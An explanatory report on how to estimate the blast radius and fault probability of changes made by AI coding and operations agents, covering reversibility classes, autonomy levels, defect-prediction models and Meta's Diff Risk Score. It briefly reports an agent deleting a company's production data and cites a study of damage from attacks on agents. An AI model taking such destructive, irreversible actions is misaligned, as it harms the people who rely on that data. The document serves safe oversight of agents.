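# Estimating the blast radius of an AI agent's change before it is applied

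## What does the blast radius of a change mean?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files and call other programs. Companies use agents to write, release and operate software, where a mistake can reach customers within seconds. Engineers use "blast radius" to mean how far such a mistake would spread. Averdunk, an engineer at IBM, uses the term for the extent of the impact that a bad configuration change or a system failure can have.

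A change is anything an agent does that alters a running system or its source. It can affect code, configuration, infrastructure or stored data, or it can be a call to an outside service such as a payment provider. Deleting a log counts as a change, but reading one does not. Many changes begin as a diff, a proposed edit to code or configuration shown as the lines it adds and removes. Developers also call this a pull request, and it "lands" when someone merges it into the shared source. An agent can also make a change directly by running a command on a production system, meaning one that real users depend on.

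Agents already make many of these changes. Guillermo Rauch, who runs the hosting company Vercel, said in June 2026 that its platform served around six million deployments a day and that coding agents triggered more than half of them, up from under 3% six months earlier. In *The Rollback Is the Product*, the blogger paddo (2026) cautions that the count includes previews, so it shows who starts changes but not how much production traffic they affect. He also cites data on 22,000 developers from the analytics firm Faros AI, which found that changes merged without review rose by 31.3%. For each change an agent proposes, a person or a rule has to decide whether the agent may proceed alone.

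### One change, from task to live system

Suppose an agent is assigned a ticket to switch off an internal testing tool. Nobody currently needs the tool, and no customer traffic depends on it.

At first, a reviewer has only the ticket and perhaps a few sentences of plan to judge the risk by, and these make the change sound safe. The agent then produces the exact change, such as a diff that flips one value in a settings file or a command that would do the same. A reviewer or a program can now look up which systems read that value, how often earlier edits to the file caused trouble, and how the new value will reach the servers. Tests and simulations can add to this information before anyone applies the change.

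In a staged rollout, the operator applies the change to a small part of the system and extends it only if nothing breaks. This gives the operator another chance to judge the change, though it may already have harmed some users by then. Once the change is applied everywhere, the operator can judge it only by how the live service behaves.

Engineers at Cloudflare, which carries and filters web traffic for other companies' sites, made almost exactly this change on 5 December 2025, according to the company's postmortem, its written analysis of the outage that followed (Cloudflare, 2025). To protect customers against a newly disclosed vulnerability, they were gradually rolling out an increase in a firewall memory buffer from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. Their testing tool could not handle the larger buffer, so they turned the tool off through a global configuration system that sends new values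 to every server within seconds. This triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years in an older version of the proxy, the software that passes requests between visitors and websites. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's HTTP traffic. The engineers had followed the standard procedure, and an agent with the same ticket and access would have caused the same outage.

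### What the radius is made of

The blast radius of a change is the harm it would do if it were wrong. It depends on what the change reaches, how much each affected thing matters, and how hard the damage is to undo.

A change's reach is not always obvious. Cloudflare's new value went to the whole fleet, but the failure affected only customers who were on the older proxy and used certain firewall rules. Someone estimating in advance, without knowing about the bug, could have counted only the whole fleet. The count is then weighted by importance, since a fault in a thousand draft web pages may matter less than a fault in one table of payments.

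Recoverability is easy to overstate because having an undo command is only weak evidence that a change can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes. R0 actions have no outside effect. R1 actions can be reversed to restore the exact earlier state. R2 actions can be made good by a known further step at a bounded cost. R3 actions require a person, an outside process or open-ended effort for recovery. R4 actions cannot be recalled or compensated for by anyone, and they include any deliberate disclosure to outsiders. An action qualifies as R1 only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent already has the authority to restore that state, and no outsider has seen or acted on the altered state in the meantime.

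Even then, restoring the old state can cause new damage. In one of their experiments, an agent edited a file, a second writer later edited a different paragraph, and a rollback restored the copy saved before the agent began. This erased the second writer's work in all four variants of the file. A three-way merge, which uses the saved copy to separate the two sets of edits, removed the agent's edit and kept the second writer's. When both edits were on the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged.

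The classes are also harder to apply than their definitions suggest. When Sufi rated 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches, 75 ratings matched the draft labels and 67 were higher. Much of the disagreement was about who might have observed the change and who could reverse it, which cannot be determined from a tool's name.

Whether an action is reversible can also depend on the cost of undoing it. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) defines an action as reversible within a budget *k* if further actions can undo its outcomes at a cost of at most *k*. Putting an item in a shopping cart is reversible within a tiny budget, but placing an order with an expensive returns process may not be. Recovery also requires undoing the consequences of a change, and *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that reverting a local file does not retract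 a release. Cloudflare's engineers restored their setting completely, but this did not undo the request failures that had occurred in the meantime.

### Fault probability and expected loss

The blast radius of a change is separate from its fault probability, which is the chance that the change causes a defect or a production incident (a failure in a live service serious enough for the operator to record it formally).

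Agents that are equally vulnerable to attack can cause very different amounts of damage. *What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?* presents a damage score for agents under attack, based on the sensitivity of the resource, the impact of the action, how far the effects spread and the cost of recovery. In a pilot with 80 scenarios, attacks succeeded against two agents equally often, 20% of the time, but one agent's damage score was 89 times the other's. An evaluation that counted only successful attacks would have rated the two agents equal, though the pilot is small and its scenarios are artificial.

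To join the two quantities, multiply them:

**expected loss = fault probability × loss if the fault occurs**

The second factor is the blast radius expressed as a cost, averaged over the fault's possible outcomes. In an invented example, a diff rewrites 3,000 lines of documentation and has a 20% chance of introducing a mistake that costs $100 to correct, so its expected loss is $20. A one-line edit to a global setting has only a 0.1% chance of failing, but failure would cost $2 million. The edit's expected loss is therefore $2,000, which is 100 times the diff's, even though the edit is 200 times less likely to go wrong.

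Multiplying the probability of a fault by its blast radius hides differences between risks. A one-in-ten chance of losing $200 and a one-in-100,000 chance of losing $2 million both come to an expected loss of $20, yet a company might reasonably let an agent take the first risk repeatedly and want a person to review the second, especially if the $2 million represents customer records that nobody can restore. The remedies also differ, since better tests reduce only the probability of a fault and a staged rollout or a backup reduces only its radius.

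Published measures do not always keep the factors apart. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, describe GuardedAct, a system that vets repairs proposed by a language model for a failing service. It defines the blast radius of an action *a* as

B(*a*) = Σ w(*s*) · p(*s* | *a*),

summed over every service *s* within three steps of the target in the dependency graph. Here w is the service's share of traffic and p the estimated probability that the action degrades it, which a simulator supplies as the fraction of simulated time the service spends in trouble. With likelihood already inside the sum, B is closer to an expected loss than to a radius, and anyone who multiplied it by a fault probability would count the likelihood twice.

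GuardedAct accounts for recoverability separately, giving each type of action a score r between 0 and 1, such as 0.90 for rolling back a configuration and 0.10 for a restart. It then computes a "rollback confidence" of 1 − (B / B_max) × (1 − r), where B_max is the largest radius among the candidate repairs, and by default executes any repair that scores 0.6 or more. Since B never exceeds B_max, a configuration rollback always scores at least 0.90 and so runs without a person, however large its radius. That may be sensible for a return to a state that once worked, but it means the estimated radius has no effect on whether the rollback runs.

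### Why the size of a diff misleads

Engineers have long used the size of a change as a rough measure of its danger, but size is a poor way to rank unrelated changes. A 3,000-line documentation change may reach a few readers, while a change to a single setting may reach every server. Keeping changes small is still sound advice for dividing up work. AWS's *Reliability*, guidance for customers of Amazon's cloud, says that a smaller change "theoretically" has a lower potential impact, and AWS's *OPS05-BP09 Make frequent, small, reversible changes* recommends small changes partly because they are easier to diagnose and roll back.

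Google had an outage of this kind on 12 June 2025. The incident report, quoted by Willison (2025), describes a policy entry with unintended blank fields that replicated around the world within seconds. Google had rolled out the code that could not handle the blanks two weeks earlier, region by region. Nothing failed during that rollout because no policy had yet triggered the faulty path. A reviewer asked which of the two changes needed more attention would very likely have picked the code.

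The blast radius of a change depends as much on how it is delivered as on the edit itself. In 2026 Cloudflare reported that most of its internal configuration changes now go out progressively, with health checks and automatic rollback, through a new component called Snapstone. The switch that caused the December outage could today reach only a small share of traffic before the system reversed it. The same edit would have a far smaller blast radius, so an estimate based only on the diff leaves out much of what determines its size.

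### How much an agent may do alone

An autonomy level is how much an agent may do without a person. For a single change, four levels cover most arrangements.

| Autonomy level | What the agent may do | When a person looks |
|---|---|---|
| Propose only | Draft the diff or recommend the action | Before; the person applies it |
| Apply after approval | Apply the change once a person agrees | Before |
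| Apply with later review | Apply the change at once | Afterwards, as a matter of routine |
| Apply alone | Apply the change at once | Only if something goes wrong |

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that there is no standard scale for agent autonomy, and published scales divide it differently. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It treats the level as a design decision separate from the agent's capability, so a very capable agent may still have to ask before every step. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) also rates capability and permission on different scales, using capability to inform the permitted level but not to determine it.

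*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft et al., 2026) defines four levels for agents that run networks and cloud services, based on the tools an agent may use. They range from a read-only copilot to a controller that acts continuously by itself. Of the 13 operational systems surveyed, eight only read and diagnose, five can propose or carry out limited changes, and none has shown broad self-directed control with independent assurance. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an Amazon team's agent that works at the propose-only level. It diagnosed a night-time fault in under 14 minutes and recommended an action in writing. The engineer on call read the brief and made the decision. Reads make up 96.9% of that agent's tool calls.

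An agent can have different levels of autonomy for different kinds of change. It might apply documentation diffs without approval but only propose edits to global settings. This requires a way to tell the two apart before a change is applied.

### Why the estimate has to come first

A change can reach its full blast radius before anyone responds. Cloudflare's change was live everywhere by 08:48, a minute after it began to spread, and the company declared an incident at 08:50, which was fast but still too late to limit the radius. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn of its coding agent, Claude Code, lasts about 45 seconds. It also finds that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them do so in more than 40%. The experienced users interrupt the agent more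 often, but an interruption helps only if it comes before the change has taken full effect.

Some actions are complete before anyone can intervene, such as an email to a customer, or the deletion of production data by an agent at the software company PocketOS. Such actions are rare. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's public interface, 0.8% appeared irreversible and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. A model made those classifications from limited context, and some of the calls may have been simulations. If the 0.8% figure is right, about 8,000 of the calls were irreversible. Asking a person to approve all of the nearly one million calls would be impractical, and finding the irreversible ones afterwards would be too late to prevent them, so they have to be identified before they run.

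### Labels on the task, signals from the change

A planning-time label is a risk or autonomy category that a task receives before the agent has produced any change. In *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI systems, someone rates how well defined the task is, how easily the output can be checked, how serious an error would be and how well the AI has done on such tasks before. A table then converts the ratings into a tier. A well-defined, checkable task with a mature record gets Tier 4, the tier with the most autonomy, if errors would be internal and correctable, but Tier 2 if they could have legal, financial or safety consequences. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists criticality and reversibility among the traits to weigh when handing over work, and recommends tighter control over deleting a database than over drafting an email. Part of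 such a label can be computed before the task starts, using the reversibility ratio defined in *Revisable by Design* (2026), a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on the tools the agent has.

Task labels take little effort to assign, and they come early enough to determine which credentials the agent receives. But the ticket about the testing tool would have received a low-risk label, because the tool was internal, the change was not expected to affect customers, and the tool could be switched back on. The change itself gave more reason for concern, since it would reach every server at once through a route with no stages. A model of fault probability might well have missed the danger, because the bug had gone unnoticed for years, but an estimate of reach could have caught it. One outage chosen as an example cannot establish whether signals taken from the change are a better basis for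 setting an agent's autonomy than labels on the task.

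## Can a commit's metadata show that it will introduce a defect?

Since at least 2000, researchers have tried to estimate, when a developer submits a change, how likely it is to introduce a defect. They call this just-in-time defect prediction and usually apply it to commits, which are sets of edits stored in a version-control system. A commit's metadata includes its size, its author, the files it changes and the earlier history of those files. A program can collect all of this in milliseconds, without analysing what the code does or asking developers how risky they think it is.

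In 2000, Mockus and Weiss published an early model for predicting defects from changes to a large telephone switch's software. They scored whole modification requests, which could each bundle many changes, and found that the chance of a defect rose with the number of subsystems touched and fell with the programmer's experience. In 2008, Kim and colleagues scored single changes using the words in the code and in developers' log messages. In 2013, Kamei, Shihab and colleagues set out 14 features that have become standard, in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance*. *Raise or Check?* (2026) uses them to decide how much extra fuzzing (automated testing with unusual inputs) a change should get.

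### The fourteen features

| Group | Feature | Why it might matter |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | Subsystems modified | A change across subsystems is harder to understand as a whole |
| Diffusion | Directories modified | The author has more places to keep consistent |
| Diffusion | Files modified | The author can more easily overlook one |
| Diffusion | Entropy: how evenly the edits spread over the files | Scattered edits are harder to track than concentrated ones |
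| Size | Lines added | More new code leaves more room for mistakes |
| Size | Lines deleted | A larger deletion is likelier to break something |
| Size | Length of the files before the change | Larger files tend to contain more defects |
| Purpose | Whether the change fixes a defect | Code that has failed before tends to fail again |
| History | Developers who edited the files earlier | Their designs and coding styles may clash |
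| History | Average time since the files' last edits | Recently edited code tends to have more defects |
| History | Number of distinct earlier changes to the files | The author has more past work to take into account |
| Experience | Author's earlier changes | Practice should reduce mistakes |
| Experience | The same count, weighted towards recent years | Recent work keeps knowledge of the code fresh |
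| Experience | Author's earlier changes to these subsystems | Familiarity with this part of the code should help |

Most of these are simple counts. Entropy is −Σ *p* log₂ *p* divided by log₂ of the number of files, where *p* is each file's share of the modified lines. The division makes it run from 0 to 1. A commit that modifies 30, 20 and 10 lines in three files has an entropy of 1.46 before the division and 0.92 after it. Recent experience counts each change made *n* years ago as 1/(*n* + 1), so an author with three changes this year, four last year and three the year before scores 3 + 2 + 1 = 6.

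The reasons in the table do not hold in every project. Changes by more experienced developers were less risky in three of the 11 projects that Kamei and colleagues studied but riskier in three others, possibly because experienced developers take on the harder parts of a system. Recently edited files were riskier in all six open-source projects, but files left unedited for longer were riskier in two of the five commercial ones. So a company cannot safely copy the weights from someone else's model or set them by intuition.

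### Scoring one commit

Kamei and colleagues turned the features into a score with logistic regression. The model multiplies each feature *x* by a weight *b* estimated from past commits, adds up the results, and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1:

*z* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₙ*x*ₙ

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Suppose a commit fixes a bug by adding 99 lines across three files. Those files last changed six days earlier, on average, and the commit's author has made 49 previous changes. The simplified model below scores this invented commit using five features and invented weights. It uses logarithms so that a few enormous commits don't dominate the fit.

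| Term | Working | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | −2.50 |
| Files modified | 0.6 × ln(1 + 3) | +0.83 |
| Lines added | 0.4 × ln(1 + 99) | +1.84 |
| Fixes a defect | 0.5 × 1 | +0.50 |
| Days since last edit | −0.2 × ln(1 + 6) | −0.39 |
| Author's earlier changes | −0.2 × ln(1 + 49) | −0.78 |
| Total, *z* | | −0.50 |

When *z* is −0.50, *p* is 0.38. Kamei and colleagues classed a change as defect-inducing when its score exceeded 0.5, so the model would not flag this one. If a newcomer with no earlier changes submitted the same diff, the last contribution would be zero, the score would rise to 0.57 and the model would flag the change.

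A score of 0.38 is also too high to use as the probability of a defect. Defective commits are a minority, so Kamei and colleagues randomly deleted clean ones from the training data until the two groups were the same size. This helps the model separate them but inflates every score. Converting the score to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), and multiplying by the real ratio of defective to clean commits undoes the inflation. In the browser project Mozilla, where about 5% of changes induced defects, the commit's odds of 0.61 become 0.61 × 5/95 = 0.032, a probability of about 3%. Using the raw score in the expected-loss formula would overstate the loss roughly twelvefold.

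### Why 68% accuracy is less than it seems

Kamei and colleagues tested their models on more than 250,000 changes from five commercial projects and six open-source ones, including Mozilla and PostgreSQL. They divided each project's changes into ten parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other nine. On average, the models classified 68% of changes correctly. They identified 64% of the defect-inducing changes (recall), and 34% of the changes they flagged were defect-inducing (precision).

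All three figures fit a hypothetical project with 1,000 changes, 200 of them defective. The model flags 376 changes, of which 128 are defective and 248 are clean. It passes the other 624, of which 72 are defective. Labeling every change clean would be right 80% of the time, compared with 68% for the model, but would identify no defects. In Mozilla, the same rule would be 95% accurate.

The 624 matter most when deciding whether to let changes through without review. About 11.5% of them are defective, compared with 20% of all changes. The score therefore cuts the risk among unreviewed changes by less than half, and people must still review more than a third of all changes. That may well be worthwhile, but a low score from such a model is far from enough to certify a change as safe.

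As defects become rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the changes a model flags. Suppose the model keeps the same recall and wrongly flags the same 31% of clean changes, but only 1% of changes are defective. Out of 10,000 changes, it catches 64 bad ones and flags 3,069 good ones, so its precision is 2%, while its accuracy rises slightly to 69%. This matters for Meta's Diff Risk Score because it predicts production incidents, which are rarer than defects because most defects never cause one.

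Researchers often report the AUC, the area under a curve that plots the defects caught against the false alarms at every possible threshold. It equals the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen defective commit above a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The share of commits that are defective does not directly affect the AUC, so a company cannot tell from a good AUC alone how many false alarms its reviewers will face.

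None of these measures accounts for blast radius. Kamei and colleagues gave every defect the same weight, partly because the severity ratings in bug reports were unreliable. The defective changes that their models missed tended to touch few files and not to be bug fixes. Cloudflare's change to one global setting had both traits.

### Finding more defects with less reading

Reviewers have limited time, and a 2,000-line commit takes longer to read than a 20-line one. Kamei and colleagues used the number of modified lines to estimate inspection effort, and asked how many defect-inducing changes a team would find if it inspected only 20% of all modified lines.

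Ranking the changes by their logistic score found 5% of the defect-inducing changes in the open-source projects and 8% in the commercial ones, whereas a random order would find 20%. The highest scores tended to belong to large commits, which used up the budget. A second model predicted the risk per line, calculated as defect status divided by the number of modified lines. Ranking changes by that prediction found 28% in the open-source projects and 43% in the commercial ones, an average of 35%.

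Suppose a 1,000-line commit has a 60% chance of introducing a defect, and twenty ten-line commits each have a 10% chance. Reviewing the large commit means reading 1,000 lines that contain 0.6 defects on average, while reviewing all twenty small ones means reading 200 lines that contain two defects on average.

The 35% comes from inspecting a fifth of the lines, not the riskiest fifth of the commits. When most commits are short, a fifth of the lines covers far more than a fifth of the commits. The ranking is also better for guiding reviewers than for deciding which diffs an agent can land alone. If a company used risk per line for that decision, some large, dangerous diffs would go through because their length lowers their score.

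### Where the labels come from

To train or test a model, researchers need past commits marked as defective or clean. Few projects record which commit caused each bug, so researchers usually reconstruct this with SZZ, an algorithm named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published it in 2005. It works backwards from the repair:

1. Search commit messages for words such as "bug" or "fixed", and for bug numbers, to find likely fixes.
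2. Check the numbers against the project's bug tracker to confirm that each fix answers a reported bug.
3. Find the lines that the fix altered, then look up the commit that last changed those lines, and label it defect-inducing.

Each step of SZZ can go wrong. If someone re-indented a faulty line after its author wrote it, the basic algorithm identifies the re-indenting commit as the source of the defect. If the fix only adds lines, SZZ has no earlier version of them to trace. For example, the code behind Google's June 2025 outage could not handle blank fields, and a fix that only added the missing check would have given SZZ no line to trace. The labels also arrive late, because a defective commit counts as clean until somebody finds and fixes the bug.

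Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with SZZ and features*, read all 11,295 issues that were linked to commits and filed as bugs in 38 Apache Software Foundation projects. In the median project, 42% of these issues did not describe faulty behaviour, and most of the misfiled ones were requests for improvements. As a result, only about half of the commits that SZZ identified as bug fixes really were.

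The errors also affect which commits SZZ labels as defect-inducing. No one had a complete record of which commits had actually introduced defects, so Herbold and colleagues compared SZZ with their own cleaned-up labels. In the median project, for every 100 defect-inducing commits in the cleaned set, SZZ found 92 and added 93 false ones. An improved version that ignores re-indenting and similar edits still added 70, because it relies on the same misfiled issues. The cleaned labels were also imperfect. In 20 cases where developers had named the defect-inducing commit in a commit message, Herbold and colleagues' method picked the right one 16 times.

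Such labels distort scores badly. A perfect detector, flagging exactly the 100 truly defective commits, would match only 92 of SZZ's 185 labels, for a measured recall of 50%. These errors can also inflate a model's score. False labels fall on code that people later improved, so a model that only recognised frequently edited code could be credited with finding defects that never existed.

Herbold and colleagues found that noisy labels did little harm when used to train real models, but much more when used to test them. They estimated whether a model could ever save money compared with checking everything or checking nothing. A model trained on noisy labels could not do so for 46% of releases when they judged it by clean labels, and for 72% when they judged it by noisy ones. The figures for commits may differ, because those models predicted defective files in a release and the noisy labels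 also had a fault in how they assigned bugs to releases. Still, a company can train on automatic labels, provided that people check the labels in the sample it uses to test the model.

Kamei and colleagues had better labels for one of their commercial projects, a telephone switching system where experts traced each failed update to the change that caused it. Companies that investigate their incidents could build a similar record, but it would cover only the defects that caused visible trouble.

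### Does reading the code help?

The 14 features capture very little of what a diff does, so researchers tried neural networks that take the code itself as input. DeepJIT (2019) processes the commit message and the changed lines. CC2Vec (2020) adds a numerical summary of the difference between the removed and the added code. *Deep Just-in-Time Defect Prediction* (Zeng and colleagues, 2021) found that a model with a single feature, the number of lines added, could match them. Part of CC2Vec's apparent lead came from training on the test commits, though without their labels.

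That was a small gain for such complex methods, and some researchers went back to designing features. *Feature Sets in Just-in-Time Defect Prediction* (Bludau and Pretschner, 2022) added 33 features drawn from each pull request's history and from the syntax tree, which represents the code's grammatical structure. On six open-source projects, the larger set improved a standard correlation measure of prediction quality by 21% on average and found 14% more defects within 20% of the changed lines. Unlike a line count, the number and depth of added syntax elements can distinguish a new loop from a new comment, and they were among the most useful features in five of the six projects.

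Language models trained on code have since outperformed DeepJIT and CC2Vec, but Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *ReDef*, doubt that the gains come from understanding the change. To avoid SZZ's errors, they collected commits that developers had later reverted and kept only those where the stated reason pointed to a defect. This gave 3,164 defective and 10,268 clean changes from 22 C and C++ projects. They trained four models on the data, then distorted the diffs, for example by swapping the added and deleted code. That swap reverses the change, so it should lower the scores of a model that understands what the change does, but the four models' scores barely changed.

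So the models were probably relying on surface patterns, such as which words appear in the diff, and a good score on past defects is weak evidence of understanding. The result does not show what a current model could infer from a diff, because the collection covers only edits within a single function and the four models (CodeBERT, CodeT5+, UniXcoder and Qwen2.5) are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), a study at Amazon's Prime Video, uses a language model only to compute features for a simple classifier.

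### Other projects and later years

A new project has no past defects to learn from, so the obvious remedy is to use a model trained on an older project. Kamei, Fukushima and colleagues tested this in *Studying Just-In-Time Defect Prediction using Cross-Project Models*, using all 110 pairings of 11 open-source projects. They had to drop the history and experience features, which a new project cannot supply.

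Each model reached an AUC between 0.74 and 0.83 on the project it was trained on, but results on other projects were erratic. The model from Bugzilla, a bug tracker, scored 0.38 on the build tool Maven-2, which is worse than guessing. Maven-2's model had the highest score on its own project, 0.83, but scored only 0.62 to 0.72 on the other ten. Overall, a model's performance on its own project had almost no correlation with its performance on others. Models trained on pooled data from several projects did much better, and their performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of models trained on the target project itself. A company with many repositories could therefore use a pooled model for a new one, but a model's record in a single repository is not a good reason to trust it in another.

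Models also become less accurate over time. McIntosh and Kamei reported in 2018 that the properties of bug-causing changes shift, and *Anticipating Bugs* (2025) lists retraining frequency among the factors that determine a model's performance. Many published tests hide this decline because they mix old and new commits at random, which lets a model train on commits made after the ones it is tested on. *KG-Commit* (Hesamolhokama, Beyrami Aghbash and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of testing on 11 Apache projects. One common type of model, built from many small decision trees, reached an AUC of 0.810 with random mixing, 0.747 when trained once on older commits and tested on later ones, and 0.768 when repeatedly retrained as commits arrived. The 2013 results of Kamei and colleagues also come from tests that ignored the order of commits, so they are probably somewhat optimistic.

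*KG-Commit* also has some of the best recent results under realistic conditions. The system maintains a graph of the whole project, linking commits, files, authors and pieces of code, and updates it in about 1.3 seconds per commit. Its average AUC was 0.809, compared with 0.792 for JITLine (an earlier model that doesn't use deep learning), 0.750 for the count of added lines alone, and 0.716 for logistic regression on the standard features. With 20% of the inspection effort, it found 65% of the defect-inducing commits, and JITLine found 63%. The 35% figure from 2013 came from other projects and a different test, so comparing it with the 65% doesn't measure progress.

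An AUC of 0.809 means that in about one in five pairs of a defective and a clean commit, the clean one is ranked as riskier. The method also doesn't beat simple ones on every project. On Spark, a data-processing project, counting added lines gave a higher AUC. When defective and clean commits were weighted equally, the graph alone did about as well as counting added lines. Hesamolhokama and colleagues improved on this by adding features from the commits' text and the surrounding project.

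They use an invented example to argue for looking beyond the commit. A developer moves the file Config.java from one package to another without changing its contents. The commit is tiny and its metadata looks harmless, but another file, ApiServer.java, still refers to the old location, so the program no longer compiles. A tool would have to examine a file that the commit does not touch to spot the fault.

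## How well do risk scores predict production incidents?

Production incidents are harmful failures that reach customers. Many defects never become incidents because the code doesn't compile, a test catches them, or few people run the faulty code. Meta calls its incidents SEVs, short for "site events". Its engineers report one when a product's core function fails and users have no workaround, when many customers report the same critical problem, or when something important goes wrong with privacy, security, pricing or billing.

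Incidents are a more useful target than defects for deciding whether an agent may act alone. Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale*, point out that "bug" changes can make up more than 75% of all changes in a project, while only a tiny fraction of changes relate to problems that customers experience. Incidents are also better labeled. Meta requires its engineers to find and record what triggered each SEV, which is often a particular diff, whereas SZZ works backwards from a fix. However, Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, note that engineers can blame the wrong change when several land close together.

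Incidents are much rarer than defects, which makes them harder to predict. *On the calibration of Just-in-time Defect Prediction* (Shahini, Bartel and Pohl, 2025) tested defect models on two open-source datasets in which 8% and 13% of commits were defective. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) counted 305 incidents, which Meta calls SEVs, among 181,052 diffs at the company, a rate of 0.17%. *Learning from Change* (Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Dutch bank ING linked about 2.4% of its change tickets to serious incidents. At Amazon's Prime Video, about 5% of production commits led to one. Each company sets its own bar for an incident, and a ticket is a different unit from a commit, so these rates don't show which company is more careful. The incident rate also affects how many false alarms a model raises, so results from one company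 can't be assumed to hold at another.

### How Meta's Diff Risk Score works

Diff Risk Score is Meta's model of how likely a diff is to cause a SEV. Meta first used it to let safer diffs land during code freezes, sensitive periods such as holidays when it had previously blocked most changes. Before that, experts listed the folders they considered most dangerous, and Meta held back any diff that touched them. Using past data, Mockus and colleagues found that these lists would have flagged 27.3% of all diffs and 38% of those that caused SEVs. A logistic regression that flagged the same share of diffs would have caught 60.8% of the SEV-causing ones. Here, a score computed from the change did considerably better than a list of dangerous folders, which, much like a task label, is written before anyone sees the change.

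The regression works like the one in the previous section but with different predictors. Meta's engineers calculated almost 100 and kept around a dozen, choosing ones that were easy to explain to developers and quick to compute. Abreu and colleagues list the following for one production version:

| Group | Predictors |
|---|---|
| Diff | Lines changed relative to file size; whether it creates new files; whether it does nothing else |
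| Diffusion | Number of files; number of people who have modified them |
| Criticality | Earlier SEV in the same file; earlier SEV in the same folder; whether a highly critical service uses the file |
| File | Complexity of the code; programming language |
| Expertise | Whether the author created the file; number of diffs the author has landed |

The criticality group matters most, and it has no counterpart among Kamei's 14 features. In the regression that Mockus and colleagues describe, knowing whether any modified file had an earlier SEV improved the model's fit more than five times as much as the next-best predictor, whether the diff touched core code.

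Diffs with more reviewers were also more likely to cause a SEV, as were diffs to files with better test coverage. Mockus and colleagues suggest that engineers already sense which code is dangerous and scrutinize it more, but still miss some problems. They decided against deploying a model whose scores seemed to encourage less reviewing or testing. If such a model controlled an agent's permissions, removing a reviewer would lower a diff's score without making the diff safer.

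The regression also can't tell what a diff does. A diff that only adds comments cannot cause a SEV, but it may get a high score if an earlier diff to the same file did. To use the content, Abreu and colleagues built a second kind of model in three steps:

1. They started with CodeLlama, a public language model for code, and continued its training on Meta's own code and past diffs. They called the result iDiffLlama-13B, after its 13 billion parameters.
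2. They fine-tuned it on labelled diffs. Each example contained the diff's title, its test plan and the changed code, followed by the label "1" if the diff had caused a SEV and "0" if it hadn't.
3. To score a new diff, they give the model everything except the label and read off the probability that the next token is "1".

If the model gives "1" a probability of 0.03 and "0" a probability of 0.97, the risk score is 0.03. Abreu and colleagues did not ask a language model to write out a score because they expected such scores to be inconsistent across diffs, which would make the ranking unreliable.

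### The 2024 results

Abreu and colleagues trained their models on diffs closed between January 2022 and early May 2023, and tested them on diffs closed between July and early October 2023. Testing on later diffs avoids the inflated results that come from mixing old and new commits. They measured the capture rate, the share of incident-causing diffs found among the X% of diffs scored riskiest. Flagging X% of diffs at random would capture X% of the incident-causing ones on average.

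| Model | Riskiest 5% | Riskiest 10% | Riskiest 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 18.7% | 27.9% | 84.6% |
| StarBERT, an older type of language model | 11.5% | 23.6% | 68.9% |
| iDiffLlama-13B without fine-tuning | 12.1% | 22.6% | 75.7% |
| iCodeLlama-34B, fine-tuned | 23.6% | 35.7% | 83.0% |
| iDiffLlama-13B, fine-tuned | 26.2% | 42.3% | 88.5% |

The best model, iDiffLlama fine-tuned on past incidents, captured 1.40, 1.52 and 1.05 times as many incidents as the regression at the three levels. Before Abreu and colleagues fine-tuned it, iDiffLlama did worse than the regression, so familiarity with code was not enough. Training on diffs also helped. iCodeLlama-34B is more than twice as large as iDiffLlama but was trained on Meta's code without the history of changes, and it captured fewer incidents than the best model at every level.

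iDiffLlama also did better in a second organisation within Meta, whose diffs it had not trained on. It captured 21.9%, 39.4% and 88.8% of 160 SEVs there, while that organisation's own regression captured 11.9%, 26.3% and 84.4%. This is more encouraging than the erratic results of moving defect models between open-source projects, although both organisations share Meta's tools and habits.

"Captured" means only that the model would have flagged the diff. Nobody knows how many of these incidents further review would have prevented, and a developer might have waited for the freeze to end and landed the diff unchanged.

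Meta has since replaced or extended the model that produced these results. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) describes a version built on the larger Llama3-70B. As an example of what Meta optimises the score for, Adams and colleagues describe flagging 10% of diffs and catching 60% of the changes that cause incidents. That would be well above the 42.3% of 2024, but they give no test data for it, so it is better read as a rough indication than as a measurement.

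### What happens to 100,000 diffs

Suppose a company lands 100,000 diffs and 100 of them each cause one incident. This 0.1% base rate is invented but close to Meta's. The table applies the published capture rates to these diffs.

| Rule | Diffs flagged | Incidents among them | Harmless diffs flagged per incident | Incidents among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, riskiest 5% | 5,000 | 18.7 | 266 | 81.3 |
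| Regression, riskiest 10% | 10,000 | 27.9 | 357 | 72.1 |
| Regression, riskiest 50% | 50,000 | 84.6 | 590 | 15.4 |
| Best 2024 language model, riskiest 10% | 10,000 | 42.3 | 235 | 57.7 |
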